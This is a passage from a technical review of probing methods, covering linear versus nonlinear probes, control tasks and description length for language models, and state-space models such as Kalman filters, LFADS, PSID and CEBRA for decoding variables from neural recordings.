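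*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the later research as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. This is too simple for the second half of the game, where Nanda and colleagues found that the correct moves could often be read out at an earlier layer than the complete board. The network therefore probably has other ways of finding them.

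The poor result for black and white was correct, but it applied only to those labels, not to the board in general. The same can happen with a relevance variable. If a brain area marks whether the stimulus on the attended side is relevant, a linear probe for "the left stimulus is relevant" may fail because that label also depends on which side the animal is attending to.

### The dispute over powerful probes

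When an MLP does better than a linear probe, the network may hold the variable in a nonlinear form, or the MLP may have learned to compute the variable for itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

They studied ELMo, an early language network that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict whether the word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. Language does not contain these tags, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which tag. They then defined

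selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's additional 0.1 points on the real task are therefore poor evidence of nonlinear structure in ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain MLPs by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

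Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy, which is to use the most accurate probe available. They regard probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the variable y and the activity h. If a probe gives the correct label probability q(y|h), then

I(y;h) ≥ H(y) − average of [−log₂ q(y|h)]

H(y) is the entropy of the variable, the average uncertainty about it in bits before one sees the activity. The last term is the probe's average loss. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter lower bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the variable or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language includes memorising its words.

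BERT, the language network that Pimentel and colleagues studied, almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, and we would learn nothing about BERT from it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should instead find a rigorous measure of how easily information can be extracted.

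Their experiments compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For parts of speech, the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in all of them, but by at most 12%. Several of the estimated differences for parts of speech were negative, which is impossible for the true values, so even these powerful probes did not extract everything from limited data.

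*Pareto Probing* (2020) agrees that accuracy alone describes the sentence, and recommends reporting how accuracy changes with the complexity of the probe. In practice the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared selectivity with Pimentel and colleagues' baseline, which measures how much information the full vector adds to a simplified version of it. The two methods had the same errors, apart from terms that do not affect the choice of probe, and largely favoured the same probes in experiments.

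### What a control task has to match

A control task assigns each word a random tag, so it becomes easier for any probe when the hidden state makes the word easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang give this as a possible reason why selectivity was higher in ELMo's second layer than in its first (31.4 against 26.0), although accuracy on the real task was slightly lower. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a more extreme case. Its probe, which prompts the language model itself for the answer, scored 74% on random tags and would have counted as the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity can therefore reflect what is in the hidden state as well as what the probe can learn.

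A control task is most useful when it matches a specific shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching, or copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run of the model, would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

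One control gave all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do from position alone. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserved the success rate at that position but broke the link between labels and individual states. The probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, so they must have picked up more than position. The average margin in AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one) was 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

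For relevance judgements, the corresponding control would shuffle the labels among each query's passages to detect a probe that only recognises the query.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how much effort it takes to predict the labels from the activity with a probe, which accuracy does not show. Suppose Alice has the activity and the labels, Bob has only the activity, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. The more easily a probe can predict the labels, the shorter her message can be.

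In their "online" version, Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe and a way of training it. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits if p is 0.9 but 3.3 bits if p is 0.1. The total length is

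L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the prediction of the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples makes expensive mistakes early on, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

The "variational" version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = D(β‖α) − average over β of Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|hᵢ)

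Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over possible weights before they see the labels, and β is the distribution after fitting. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between them is large if the fitted weights must be precise and far from the weights α makes likely.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using an MLP with two hidden layers. The table gives the online lengths in thousands of bits. Layer 0 is ELMo's input, where a word has the same vector in every sentence.

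| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. At layer 1 the accuracies differed by less than six points, but the code lengths by a factor of more than five. The variational version gave similar results, and the code lengths stayed stable across ten settings of the probe.

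Usable information takes another approach and limits the kind of probe allowed. It comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which uses the example of encrypted messages. An intercepted message may contain full information about an opponent's plans, but almost none that someone without the key can use. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, write the usable information for a family V of probes as

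I_V(h→y) = H(y) − min over f in V of the average of [−log₂ f(y|h)]

If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information. In the example with c and m, the mutual information is one bit, but the usable information for linear probes is zero. Adding the unit that holds cm raises the usable information to one bit without changing the mutual information, so processing can create usable information.

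The right-hand side has the same form as Pimentel and colleagues' lower bound. They regard any shortfall from the mutual information as an error in the estimate, whereas Dubois and colleagues regard the restricted quantity as the one worth measuring. Much of the dispute over probes is about which of these quantities to measure. A powerful probe is appropriate for testing whether the information is present at all, but a probe used to show that later stages can easily read the information should be no more powerful than those stages.

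*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures how much the activity provides beyond what another variable already does. In a study of document relevance, it could measure how much information about relevance a hidden state provides beyond simple word overlap.

### When the probe does the computation

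As with decoding from the retina, a strong probe may succeed because the network's activity still contains the inputs, even if the network never computed the variable. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding from such a result that the network did compute it. The same problem can also arise in causal tests that allow unrestricted nonlinear maps.

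In one of their tasks, a network must estimate a stimulus from the activity of two simulated populations of 50 neurons that both respond to it. The reliability of each population varies from trial to trial. An ideal observer would compute the posterior, the probability of every possible stimulus value given the input. Earlier research had suggested that networks trained on such tasks come to represent the posterior without being trained to do so.

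Kalburge and Lengyel fitted two probes to decode the posterior from the network's hidden layer, one linear and the other an MLP with 512 hidden units. They fitted a third probe, also an MLP, to reconstruct the original input. They reasoned that a layer that has turned its input into a posterior should contain what is needed for the posterior and little else. They call this the functional information bottleneck, a version of the information bottleneck that uses the probes' losses in place of mutual information.

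They compared the trained networks with a "copycat", whose hidden layer simply copies the input, and with a layer built to encode the posterior. The posterior was easy to decode from the copycat, because the MLP could compute it from the copied input. The input probe reconstructed the input well from the copycat but poorly from the purpose-built layer. In most conditions the trained networks resembled the copycat. The posterior could be decoded well from them, but they had discarded hardly any more of the input than the copycat had.

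The requirement to discard the input is strict, because a network could compute a posterior and still keep the input in case it becomes useful later. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore recognise a weaker form of representation, in which the irrelevant details remain but a linear probe can read out the posterior without them. Even this test needs the copycat for comparison. In the task described above, the form of the noise makes the logarithm of the posterior a weighted sum of the inputs, so the copycat passes too.

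In a harder task, where the network had to estimate the sum of two stimuli, the linear probe did better on the trained network than on the copycat, but worse than on the purpose-built layer. The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks.

The method requires a known posterior, so it is hard to apply to real brains or language models, but the input probe is more widely useful. In a transformer, much of the input can remain in the residual stream up to late layers. If a probe can recover the main words of a query and a passage from a hidden state, an MLP trained on that state may be computing relevance itself rather than decoding it.

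### How much nonlinear probes gain in practice

The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that several studies obtained higher accuracy with more complex probes but saw much the same trends. In *Dynamical Parameters* (2026), Yang, Dong and colleagues also found small gains. They probed nine time-series forecasting models for the parameters that had generated each series, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. They then divided each probe's correlation with the true value by that of an ideal estimator. For linear probes, the median ratio over 63 combinations of model and series type was 0.98.

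The researchers also tried MLPs in 19 cases, including the two types of series with the lowest scores. The median ratio rose by 0.046 for oscillations and by 0.029 for seasonal series. Linear probes had scored only 0.49 to 0.80 on oscillations, so most of the shortfall remained. Part of it may be unavoidable, because the ideal estimator received details, such as the phase and the noise level, that the models did not.

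Neither kind of probe could recover the slope of a trend from TimesFM 3. The slope was almost perfectly decodable from eight of the other models, but for TimesFM 3 the ratio was only 0.37, and an MLP did not help. Yet when the slope changed, TimesFM 3's forecasts changed by almost exactly the right amount, so the slope must affect them in a form, or by a route, that the probes missed.

Yang and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the raw series, a simple check that many studies omit. Slope was as easy to decode from the raw series as from the hidden states, so the models had merely preserved it. For three other types of series, including damped oscillations, linear probes performed at chance on the raw data but very well on the hidden states, so the models had made the parameter linearly accessible.

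Nonlinear decoders often predict movement from motor cortex recordings better than linear ones do. In *Revealing unexpected complex encoding but simple decoding mechanisms in motor cortex*, Li, Zhu and colleagues suspected that activity unrelated to movement caused this gap. Using data from three monkeys as they reached, they trained a neural network to separate each neuron's movement-related activity from the rest. They then predicted velocity from the movement-related part with a linear Kalman filter and with a nonlinear network. The two decoders' performance no longer differed significantly in any of the three data sets, and the researchers suggested that the motor cortex may use a linear readout.

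The eLife reviewers did not accept this inference. The separation is nonlinear, so the whole path from recorded activity to predicted movement is nonlinear even when its last step is a Kalman filter. The separating network's training objective also included a linear readout of behaviour, which favours linear decoding afterwards. One reviewer thought the result might even show the opposite, since the brain would first need a similar nonlinear step. Another warned that the separation could move information from one neuron to another.

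Li, Zhu and colleagues replied that their conclusion was only a suggestion, and softened the wording. They also argued that the remainder contained little information about movement, and that the brain might filter out irrelevant activity before reading out the rest. The reviewers' main objection still holds, because the separation and the Kalman filter together form a nonlinear probe. The statistical evidence for equality is also weak, because each test compared only five cross-validation scores with five others, too few to rule out a modest difference. The study shows that a linear decoder can succeed after suitable preprocessing, but not whether the brain does anything similar.

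### Do networks represent variables linearly?

The success of linear probes has encouraged a more general idea, the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known form is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

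The strong version is that networks linearly represent all the features they use, and the weak version is that they linearly represent some of them. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version. Researchers have found linear representations of the Othello board, the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the political leaning of a text. But the weak version is hard to refute, because showing that one feature is not represented linearly leaves open whether others are.

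Counterexamples have refuted the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Some language models arrange numbers in a spiral when they add, and one kind of recurrent network encodes a token's position by the size of a vector instead of its direction.

A circular code does not necessarily defeat a linear probe, though. Suppose that day d, numbered from 0 to 6, has the coordinates

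(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

A linear classifier can separate any single day from the rest, because a straight line can cut any one point off the circle. It can also separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the days that lie between them. A linear probe that predicts d itself can explain at most 66% of the variance, even without noise, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. A linear probe that predicts the cosine and sine instead recovers both perfectly, so the result depends on the choice of labels, as it did with Othello.

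Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of transformers forces them to use linear codes. Attention moves information between positions by a linear map, and another linear map turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token. They prove that any feature decoded through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context. But their definition of such a feature already requires it to be linearly decodable, so the theorem cannot show that all features must be linearly decodable. Transformers also contain MLP layers, which can use nonlinear codes.

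Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output with an MLP. In some runs the MLP was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was only about 20% accurate. In other runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. The nonlinear readout therefore allowed, but did not force, the network to use a code that linear probes read poorly.

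Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and data set. Several of the theorems they review apply only to the last layer, so the mathematical support for such claims is also narrower than many papers imply.

### Choosing a probe

Neither kind of probe is the right choice for every study, and fitting both is usually cheap. A reasonable procedure is:

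1. Write down more than one definition of the variable before fitting anything. If context could reverse its meaning, include a version relative to the context. If it is periodic, use the sine and cosine. Choose between the definitions on validation data, as one would choose a layer.

2. Fit a linear probe and a nonlinear one to the same training data and tune them equally carefully. A nonlinear probe that does clearly worse than the linear one on validation data is overfitting or badly trained, and says nothing about the code.

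3. If the two do about equally well, and better than the null distribution allows, report the variable as linearly accessible. If neither does, the variable may still be present in a form that neither probe could learn from the available data.

4. If the nonlinear probe does clearly better, look for a missing combination first. Adding products of the activations with a known context variable to the linear probe may close the gap and show what the nonlinear probe was using.

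5. If a gap remains, fit the same nonlinear probe to the raw input and to a control task that matches the most likely shortcut. Test as well whether the input can be reconstructed from the hidden state. If it can, and the probe does just as well on the raw input, the probe may be doing the computation.

6. To compare layers or models with similar accuracy, use description length, or at least plot accuracy against the number of training examples.

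## State-space models: recovering a variable that changes over time

Many relevance variables change slowly. In Hajnal and colleagues' experiment with mice, the same kind of stimulus stayed relevant for a whole part of the session, but each probe received only 50 milliseconds of activity. Short windows are useful for finding out when context is decodable. But estimating the context itself from one window wastes information, because the activity just before the window is also evidence about a variable that has hardly had time to change.

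A probe can use a longer stretch of activity, such as the 14 time bins in Glaser and colleagues' study, but each extra bin adds one weight per neuron. A state-space model usually needs far fewer parameters because the researcher assumes a simple rule for how the variable changes, and the weights for past activity follow from that rule. This helps most with noisy brain recordings.

### The linear model

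With inputs included, the linear state-space model is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)
y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

This is the earlier model with measured inputs added, written in standard notation. The latent state is now x(t) instead of z, and it usually has far fewer entries than there are neurons. The recorded activity is now y(t) instead of h, so y(t) is not the label here. A and C have the same roles as before. The vector u(t) holds measured inputs, such as a cue on the screen, and B describes how they affect the state. The noise w(t) represents everything else that changes the state, including input from unrecorded brain areas, and v(t) is the noise in the recorded activity. In the standard version, w(t) and v(t) are Gaussian, with covariance matrices Q and R respectively, and independent from one time step to the next.

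Without input or noise, certain patterns in the state shrink or grow by a fixed factor at each step, and these factors are the eigenvalues of A. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9 falls to about a third of its size in ten steps, and a pair of complex eigenvalues produces an oscillation. If an area's dynamics are linear, it needs an eigenvalue close to 1 to hold context in memory without external input.

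Leaving out u(t) can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about memory. In *Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior*, Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2024) give the example of a subject whose hand follows a target that moves up and down once a second. Activity in motor cortex will have the same one-second rhythm, and the rhythm will appear in A if the model leaves out the target's position. In a simulation, their method, which uses both the input and the behaviour, recovered the eigenvalues related to behaviour with a normalised error of 0.00083. Three methods that left out the input, the behaviour or both had errors between 0.75 and 1.1, about as large as the eigenvalues themselves. Similarly, if a cue for the relevant feature stays on the screen, leaving out u(t) can make a purely visual response look like memory for context.

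A time step can also be a whole trial. *Exploiting correlations across trials and behavioral sessions to improve neural decoding* (2024) presents a state-space model of the structure of behaviour across trials and sessions, and a second model that shares structure in the neural activity. In data from 433 mouse sessions and 270 brain regions, these decoders predicted four kinds of behaviour more accurately than traditional ones. If the same stimulus stays relevant for long blocks, a model can predict which stimulus is relevant fairly well from the block structure alone, so the researcher should also score the model without the neural activity as a baseline.

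### Predict, compare, correct

If A, B, C, Q and R are known, the Kalman filter estimates the current state from all activity so far. At each step it updates a best estimate m and a covariance matrix P, which describes the uncertainty of m. The equations below are essentially those in *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (Huml, Wenger and Cunningham, 2026).

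1. Predict the state from the last estimate: m⁻ = A m(t−1) + B u(t−1), with uncertainty P⁻ = A P(t−1) Aᵀ + Q.

2. Compare the predicted activity with the recorded activity: e = y(t) − C m⁻. The expected size of this error is G = C P⁻ Cᵀ + R.

3. Correct the prediction: m(t) = m⁻ + K e and P(t) = P⁻ − K C P⁻, where K = P⁻ Cᵀ G⁻¹.

K is the gain. It is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the recording is noisy.

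A one-dimensional example shows how much the past can help. Let

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t), with Var(w) = 0.19
y(t) = x(t) + v(t), with Var(v) = 1

In the long run, x has a variance of 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1, the same as the observation noise. With a single observation, the best estimate of x is therefore y/2, with an error variance of 0.50.

By the next step, the state has drifted a little, and the uncertainty rises to 0.81 × 0.50 + 0.19 = 0.595. The new observation reduces it to 0.595 / 1.595 ≈ 0.37. Later observations bring it to 0.33, then 0.31, and it settles where each correction exactly offsets the drift. At that point P = P⁻ / (P⁻ + 1) and P⁻ = 0.81P + 0.19, so

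0.81P² + 0.38P − 0.19 = 0

The positive solution is P ≈ 0.30. In this example the gain has the same value, so the filter becomes

m(t) = 0.9 m(t−1) + 0.30 [y(t) − 0.9 m(t−1)] ≈ 0.63 m(t−1) + 0.30 y(t)

The estimate is a weighted sum of the observations, with a weight of 0.30 on the present one, 0.19 on the one before, 0.12 on the one before that, and so on. The filter is therefore a linear probe that uses many past observations as well as the present one, and two numbers determine all its weights. A probe with enough past bins could learn the same weights from labelled data, but it would need more data.

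A smoother also uses later activity. It runs the filter forwards through the recording, then goes backwards through it to revise each estimate. In the example, smoothing lowers the error variance to 0.22, less than half the variance achievable from a single observation.

### Fitting the model, and what changes for spike counts

Researchers usually have to estimate the matrices as well. The usual method, expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess at the parameters and then alternates between two steps. The first runs the smoother to obtain the expected states, their uncertainty and the covariance of consecutive states. The second uses these to update the parameters, much as in ordinary regression. It estimates A by predicting each state from the one before, C by predicting the activity from the state, and Q and R from the variance left over. Each round raises the likelihood of the recorded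 activity or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum, so it is worth running from several starting points. Another method, subspace identification, finds the states without iteration, using linear algebra on the relationship between past and future activity.

Spike counts do not fit the Gaussian assumption. They cannot be negative, and their variance tends to grow with their mean. A more suitable model treats the count of neuron i as a Poisson variable whose rate depends on the state:

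yᵢ(t) ~ Poisson(exp(cᵢ·x(t) + dᵢ))

The exponential keeps the rate positive, but the correction step no longer has an exact formula, so researchers have to approximate it. Huml and colleagues instead smooth the spikes over time, apply the transformation 2√(y + 3/8) to make the variance nearly constant, and then use a Gaussian model.

### Smoothness that comes from the model

The output of a filter or smoother can look like a slowly changing variable even when the data contain none. If the filter from the example receives white noise, in which time steps are unrelated, it still computes 0.63 m(t−1) + 0.30 y(t), so its successive estimates have a correlation of 0.63. The smoother's successive estimates have a correlation of 0.90, the same as for the latent state that the model assumes.

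We can detect the problem by testing how well the filter predicts the next observation. On data that the model describes correctly, its predictions have an error variance of 1.44, compared with 2 for always predicting the mean. On white noise with the same variance, the filter's error variance is 2.25, which is worse than predicting the mean. Fitting the parameters also helps if there is enough data, because A = 0 fits white noise better than A = 0.9. But many methods fix part of the smoothness in advance, and a smooth latent state from such a method is not evidence of a slowly changing variable in the brain.

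Smoothing also distorts timing. Suppose the true state jumps to a new level and stays there. On average, the filter needs five observations to cover 90% of the distance to its own new level. The smoother also uses activity from after the jump, so its estimate moves too early and has covered 39% of the distance one step before the jump. A relevance variable that appears in a smoothed latent state shortly before the cue may therefore come entirely from activity after the cue. Claims about onset times should rest on a filter or on unsmoothed activity.

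### Why the axes of a latent state have no meaning of their own

Take any invertible matrix T and replace x by x′ = Tx. If the other parameters change to match,

A′ = T A T⁻¹, B′ = T B, C′ = C T⁻¹

and the state noise becomes Tw, then C′x′ = C T⁻¹ T x = C x. The new model assigns the same probability to every possible recording as the old one, so no amount of neural data can decide between them.

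If a two-dimensional state has relevance on its first axis and arousal on its second, rotating it by 45 degrees gives a model that fits equally well, but each axis now mixes the two variables. The first axis can still correlate with relevance, so that correlation does not show that the axis represents relevance alone.

The change does not affect the eigenvalues of A, the predicted activity, or what an unpenalised linear probe can decode from the whole state. Fitting a probe to all the latent dimensions together is therefore safer than examining them one at a time.

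To give an individual axis a meaning, a researcher has to add a measured input, a label or a constraint. A measured input singles out the direction in which it pushes the state. Musacchio (2026), in *Sparse component analysis*, explains how a constraint favoring sparse activity can identify axes that variance alone would not. If one process occupies the state (1,0) and another the state (0,1), and the two never overlap, the absolute values of the coordinates always sum to 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises the sum to 1.41, so the sparsity criterion selects the original axes. But this criterion is an assumption about the brain. Relevance and arousal may well vary at the same time, and then the sparsest axes need not correspond to either.

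### Models fitted without labels

Gaussian-process factor analysis (GPFA) models each latent dimension as a random smooth curve and each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of these curves plus noise. A function chosen in advance, called the kernel, specifies how the correlation between a curve's values at two moments falls as the time between them grows. According to *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (2021), this amounts to simple linear dynamics. Models that switch between several linear systems allow more complicated behaviour.

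*LFADS* (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems; Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) replaced the matrix A with a recurrent neural network, the generator. An encoder network processes the whole trial forwards and backwards to estimate the generator's initial state, and the generator runs forward from there. Its activity passes through a small number of latent factors, and weighted sums of these give the logarithm of each neuron's firing rate. Another network, the controller, infers inputs to the generator at each time step to account for activity that the generator could not have produced on its own.

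An inferred input is estimated rather than measured, and the estimate depends on how the method divides the activity between dynamics and input. An input that looks like a context signal arriving from another area may therefore not be one. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for recordings from many brain regions, notes that the prior on these inputs keeps them smooth over time. It also describes how the method guards against a network that merely copies the spike data it receives, by corrupting a random part of the data during training and scoring the reconstruction only on that part.

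Huml and colleagues compare methods on the four data sets of the Neural Latents Benchmark. MC Maze, the data set with the most trials, contains recordings of 140 motor cortex neurons over 1,720 reaching trials. Velocity decoded from the LFADS output had an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.91, compared with 0.64 for GPFA and 0.60 for a Kalman filter. On recordings from frontal cortex during a timing task, which are closer to the study of relevance, LFADS predicted the activity of held-out neurons with a gain of 0.18 bits per spike over average firing rates, compared with 0.12 for GPFA. These results are credible partly because LFADS outperformed the method that Huml and colleagues propose, CASSM, which scored about the same as the Kalman filter.

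The advantage of LFADS depends on having many trials. In simulations with 100 trials, it was clearly better than the linear methods for 100 neurons but lost its advantage as the number of neurons grew to 10,000. On a zebrafish recording with 96 trials and about 88,000 neurons, its squared error was 0.038, compared with 0.035 for a version of CASSM that uses each neuron's location, a difference well within the uncertainty of both estimates.

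### Models that put behaviour first

The variable of interest often accounts for only a small part of the neural activity. An unsupervised model with few latent dimensions will use them for the strongest patterns, which may not include relevance. Preferential subspace identification (PSID) instead models one signal while giving priority to the dynamics relevant to another, according to Shanechi Lab's *(I)PSID*.

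PSID divides the latent state into x₁, which affects behaviour, and x₂, which does not. It first projects future behaviour onto past neural activity to find the combinations of past activity that best predict behaviour. These become x₁. If the model has more dimensions than x₁ uses, a second projection finds x₂, the states that explain the remaining neural activity. The method then estimates the model's matrices by least squares. It needs behaviour only for training, since on new data a Kalman filter computes the states from neural activity alone. *Identifying behavioral links to neural dynamics of multifiber photometry recordings* applies the same scheme to a network of brain areas involved in the social behaviour of mice.

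*Dissociative and prioritized modeling of behaviorally relevant neural dynamics* (Sani, Pesaran and Shanechi, 2024) introduces DPAD, a nonlinear successor. DPAD first trains a recurrent network to predict behaviour from past neural activity. It then learns how the network's state relates to the neural activity, and in two further steps adds a second network to model the remaining neural activity. DPAD also accepts categorical labels and labels that are missing at most time steps. This suits relevance variables, which often have only two values and may be observable only at certain moments in an experiment. In one test, DPAD predicted from neural activity whether a monkey was reaching, holding, returning or resting.

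*BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) extends the approach with a model that also receives measured inputs. One comparison in the paper is with U-BRAID, the same model without the behaviour-first training stage, which isolates the effect of that stage. A monkey moved a cursor to a series of random targets, and the models forecast the position and velocity of its fingertip 200 milliseconds ahead. The table gives the correlation between the forecast and true values for 16 and 64 latent dimensions.

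| Model | Puts behaviour first | Receives target position | 16 dimensions | 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAID | yes | yes | 0.804 | 0.797 |
| U-BRAID | no | yes | 0.766 | 0.805 |
| Linear BRAID | yes | yes | 0.745 | 0.741 |
| DPAD | yes | no | 0.671 | 0.735 |

Putting behaviour first helped with 16 dimensions, but the unsupervised version did just as well with 64. The unsupervised version could therefore capture the information about movement, but it needed more dimensions to do so. A larger unsupervised model may be enough for decoding alone. The behaviour-first stage is more useful when the researcher wants a small state to examine.

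The target's position seems to have mattered more than nonlinearity, since even linear BRAID did better than DPAD. However, the forecasts also used the target's position during the 200 milliseconds, and because a monkey's hand usually moves towards the target, this position could help predict the movement without any neural activity. A context cue used as the input would create the same problem, because the latent state could contain the context even if the recorded neurons did not. To prevent this, BRAID first predicts behaviour from neural activity alone, then trains on that prediction instead of the behaviour itself.

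Sani and colleagues also used DPAD to test which parts of the model need to be nonlinear. The model has four parts: the mapping from activity to the state, the state's own dynamics, and the readouts from the state to activity and to behaviour. Across four movement data sets, making only the behaviour readout nonlinear worked about as well as making all four parts nonlinear. BRAID gave a similar result. Nonlinear readouts raised the correlation from 0.745 to 0.804, while nonlinear dynamics alone lowered it to 0.712. So linear dynamics may describe these brain areas well even where a linear probe on the latent state is not enough.

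### Contrastive embeddings

CEBRA, from Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, has no equation for how the state evolves and makes no attempt to reconstruct the spikes. It is therefore not a state-space model in the strict sense, but researchers use it for the same purpose. A neural network maps short windows of activity to points in a space with few dimensions. For each window h, training requires a positive example h₊ with a similar label, such as a nearby position of the animal, and several negative examples hᵢ drawn more widely. The network minimises the average of

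−s(h, h₊) + log Σᵢ exp s(h, hᵢ)

where s measures how similar two embedded points are. The loss is low when windows with similar labels end up close together and others far apart. Without labels, windows that are close in time can serve as positive examples.

Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA on hippocampal recordings from rats running along a 1.6-metre track. They decoded the rat's position with a median error of about 5 cm, compared with a published 12 cm for pi-VAE, an earlier method that also uses labels. These figures exaggerate CEBRA's advantage because the original pi-VAE could not combine several time steps. CEBRA still did better after the researchers added this ability to pi-VAE.

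The control with shuffled labels is more important for interpretation. Training with position and direction gave an error of 5.8 cm, compared with 44.7 cm for training with shuffled labels. Always guessing the middle of the track would give about 40 cm if the rat were equally likely to be anywhere on it. The control is necessary because training with position labels encourages an embedding in which position varies smoothly, so a plot showing that pattern is weak evidence by itself.

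The version trained only on time produced a similar embedding, which is better evidence that position is a major source of variation in the activity. But that version is also biased towards smooth embeddings, because it places neighbouring moments close together. CEBRA's embeddings were also more similar across rats than those of the methods it was compared with. Under certain conditions, its mathematics limits the choice of coordinates, whereas a general nonlinear model can bend its latent space in many ways without changing the fit.

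Comparisons between these groups depend heavily on who runs them. With 64 dimensions, the BRAID study reports correlations with behaviour of 0.589 for LFADS, 0.751 for CEBRA and 0.809 for BRAID. But it ran LFADS with the original settings and gave it neither behaviour nor target positions. Huml and colleagues report that, in another analysis of random-target reaching, LFADS reached an R² of 0.62 for velocity (a correlation of roughly 0.79) with settings tuned by the benchmark's team. *BrainWideBench* tunes the LFADS penalties separately for each session and task, which seems the minimum for a fair test.

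### Newer methods and a challenge to fixed axes

Recent work has focused on the weaknesses of these models. Huml and colleagues designed CASSM for recordings with many more neurons than trials, where approximations can make a model overconfident. With 1,000 simulated neurons, CASSM's 95% intervals contained the true firing rates 91.9% of the time, compared with 74.3% for a fast approximate version of GPFA. In decoding relevance, an interval that is too narrow around a latent state can make a weak signal look certain.

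*BAND* presents a behaviour-supervised method for capturing corrections during a movement, and considers whether linear dynamics are enough when a force pushes a monkey's hand off course. The correction is mostly an oscillation at about 5 Hz, which a linear model can represent once it has begun. The abrupt onset is not linear, but a Kalman smoother such as PSID's can still use each new observation to move its estimate in the right direction. Good tracking with a linear model is therefore only weak evidence that the underlying dynamics are linear.

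In *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2023) question the assumption, made by most interpretable decoders, that some direction in the neural activity reliably correlates with the variable. In a task where a monkey turned a pedal by hand, they found that very different patterns of activity could accompany nearly the same movement. Their decoder, MINT, therefore stores typical paths of neural activity and the behaviour that accompanied them. Given new spikes, it finds the most likely point on or between the stored paths and outputs the behaviour for that point.

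In the final version, published in 2025, MINT did better than other interpretable decoders in every comparison and better than flexible machine-learning methods in 37 of 42. Neither MINT nor a more traditional decoder could generalise reliably to new tasks, so a coding axis found in one task may not work in another. These results come mostly from decoding movement, however, and a context variable with two values may behave differently.

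### How many dimensions, and what a good fit leaves open

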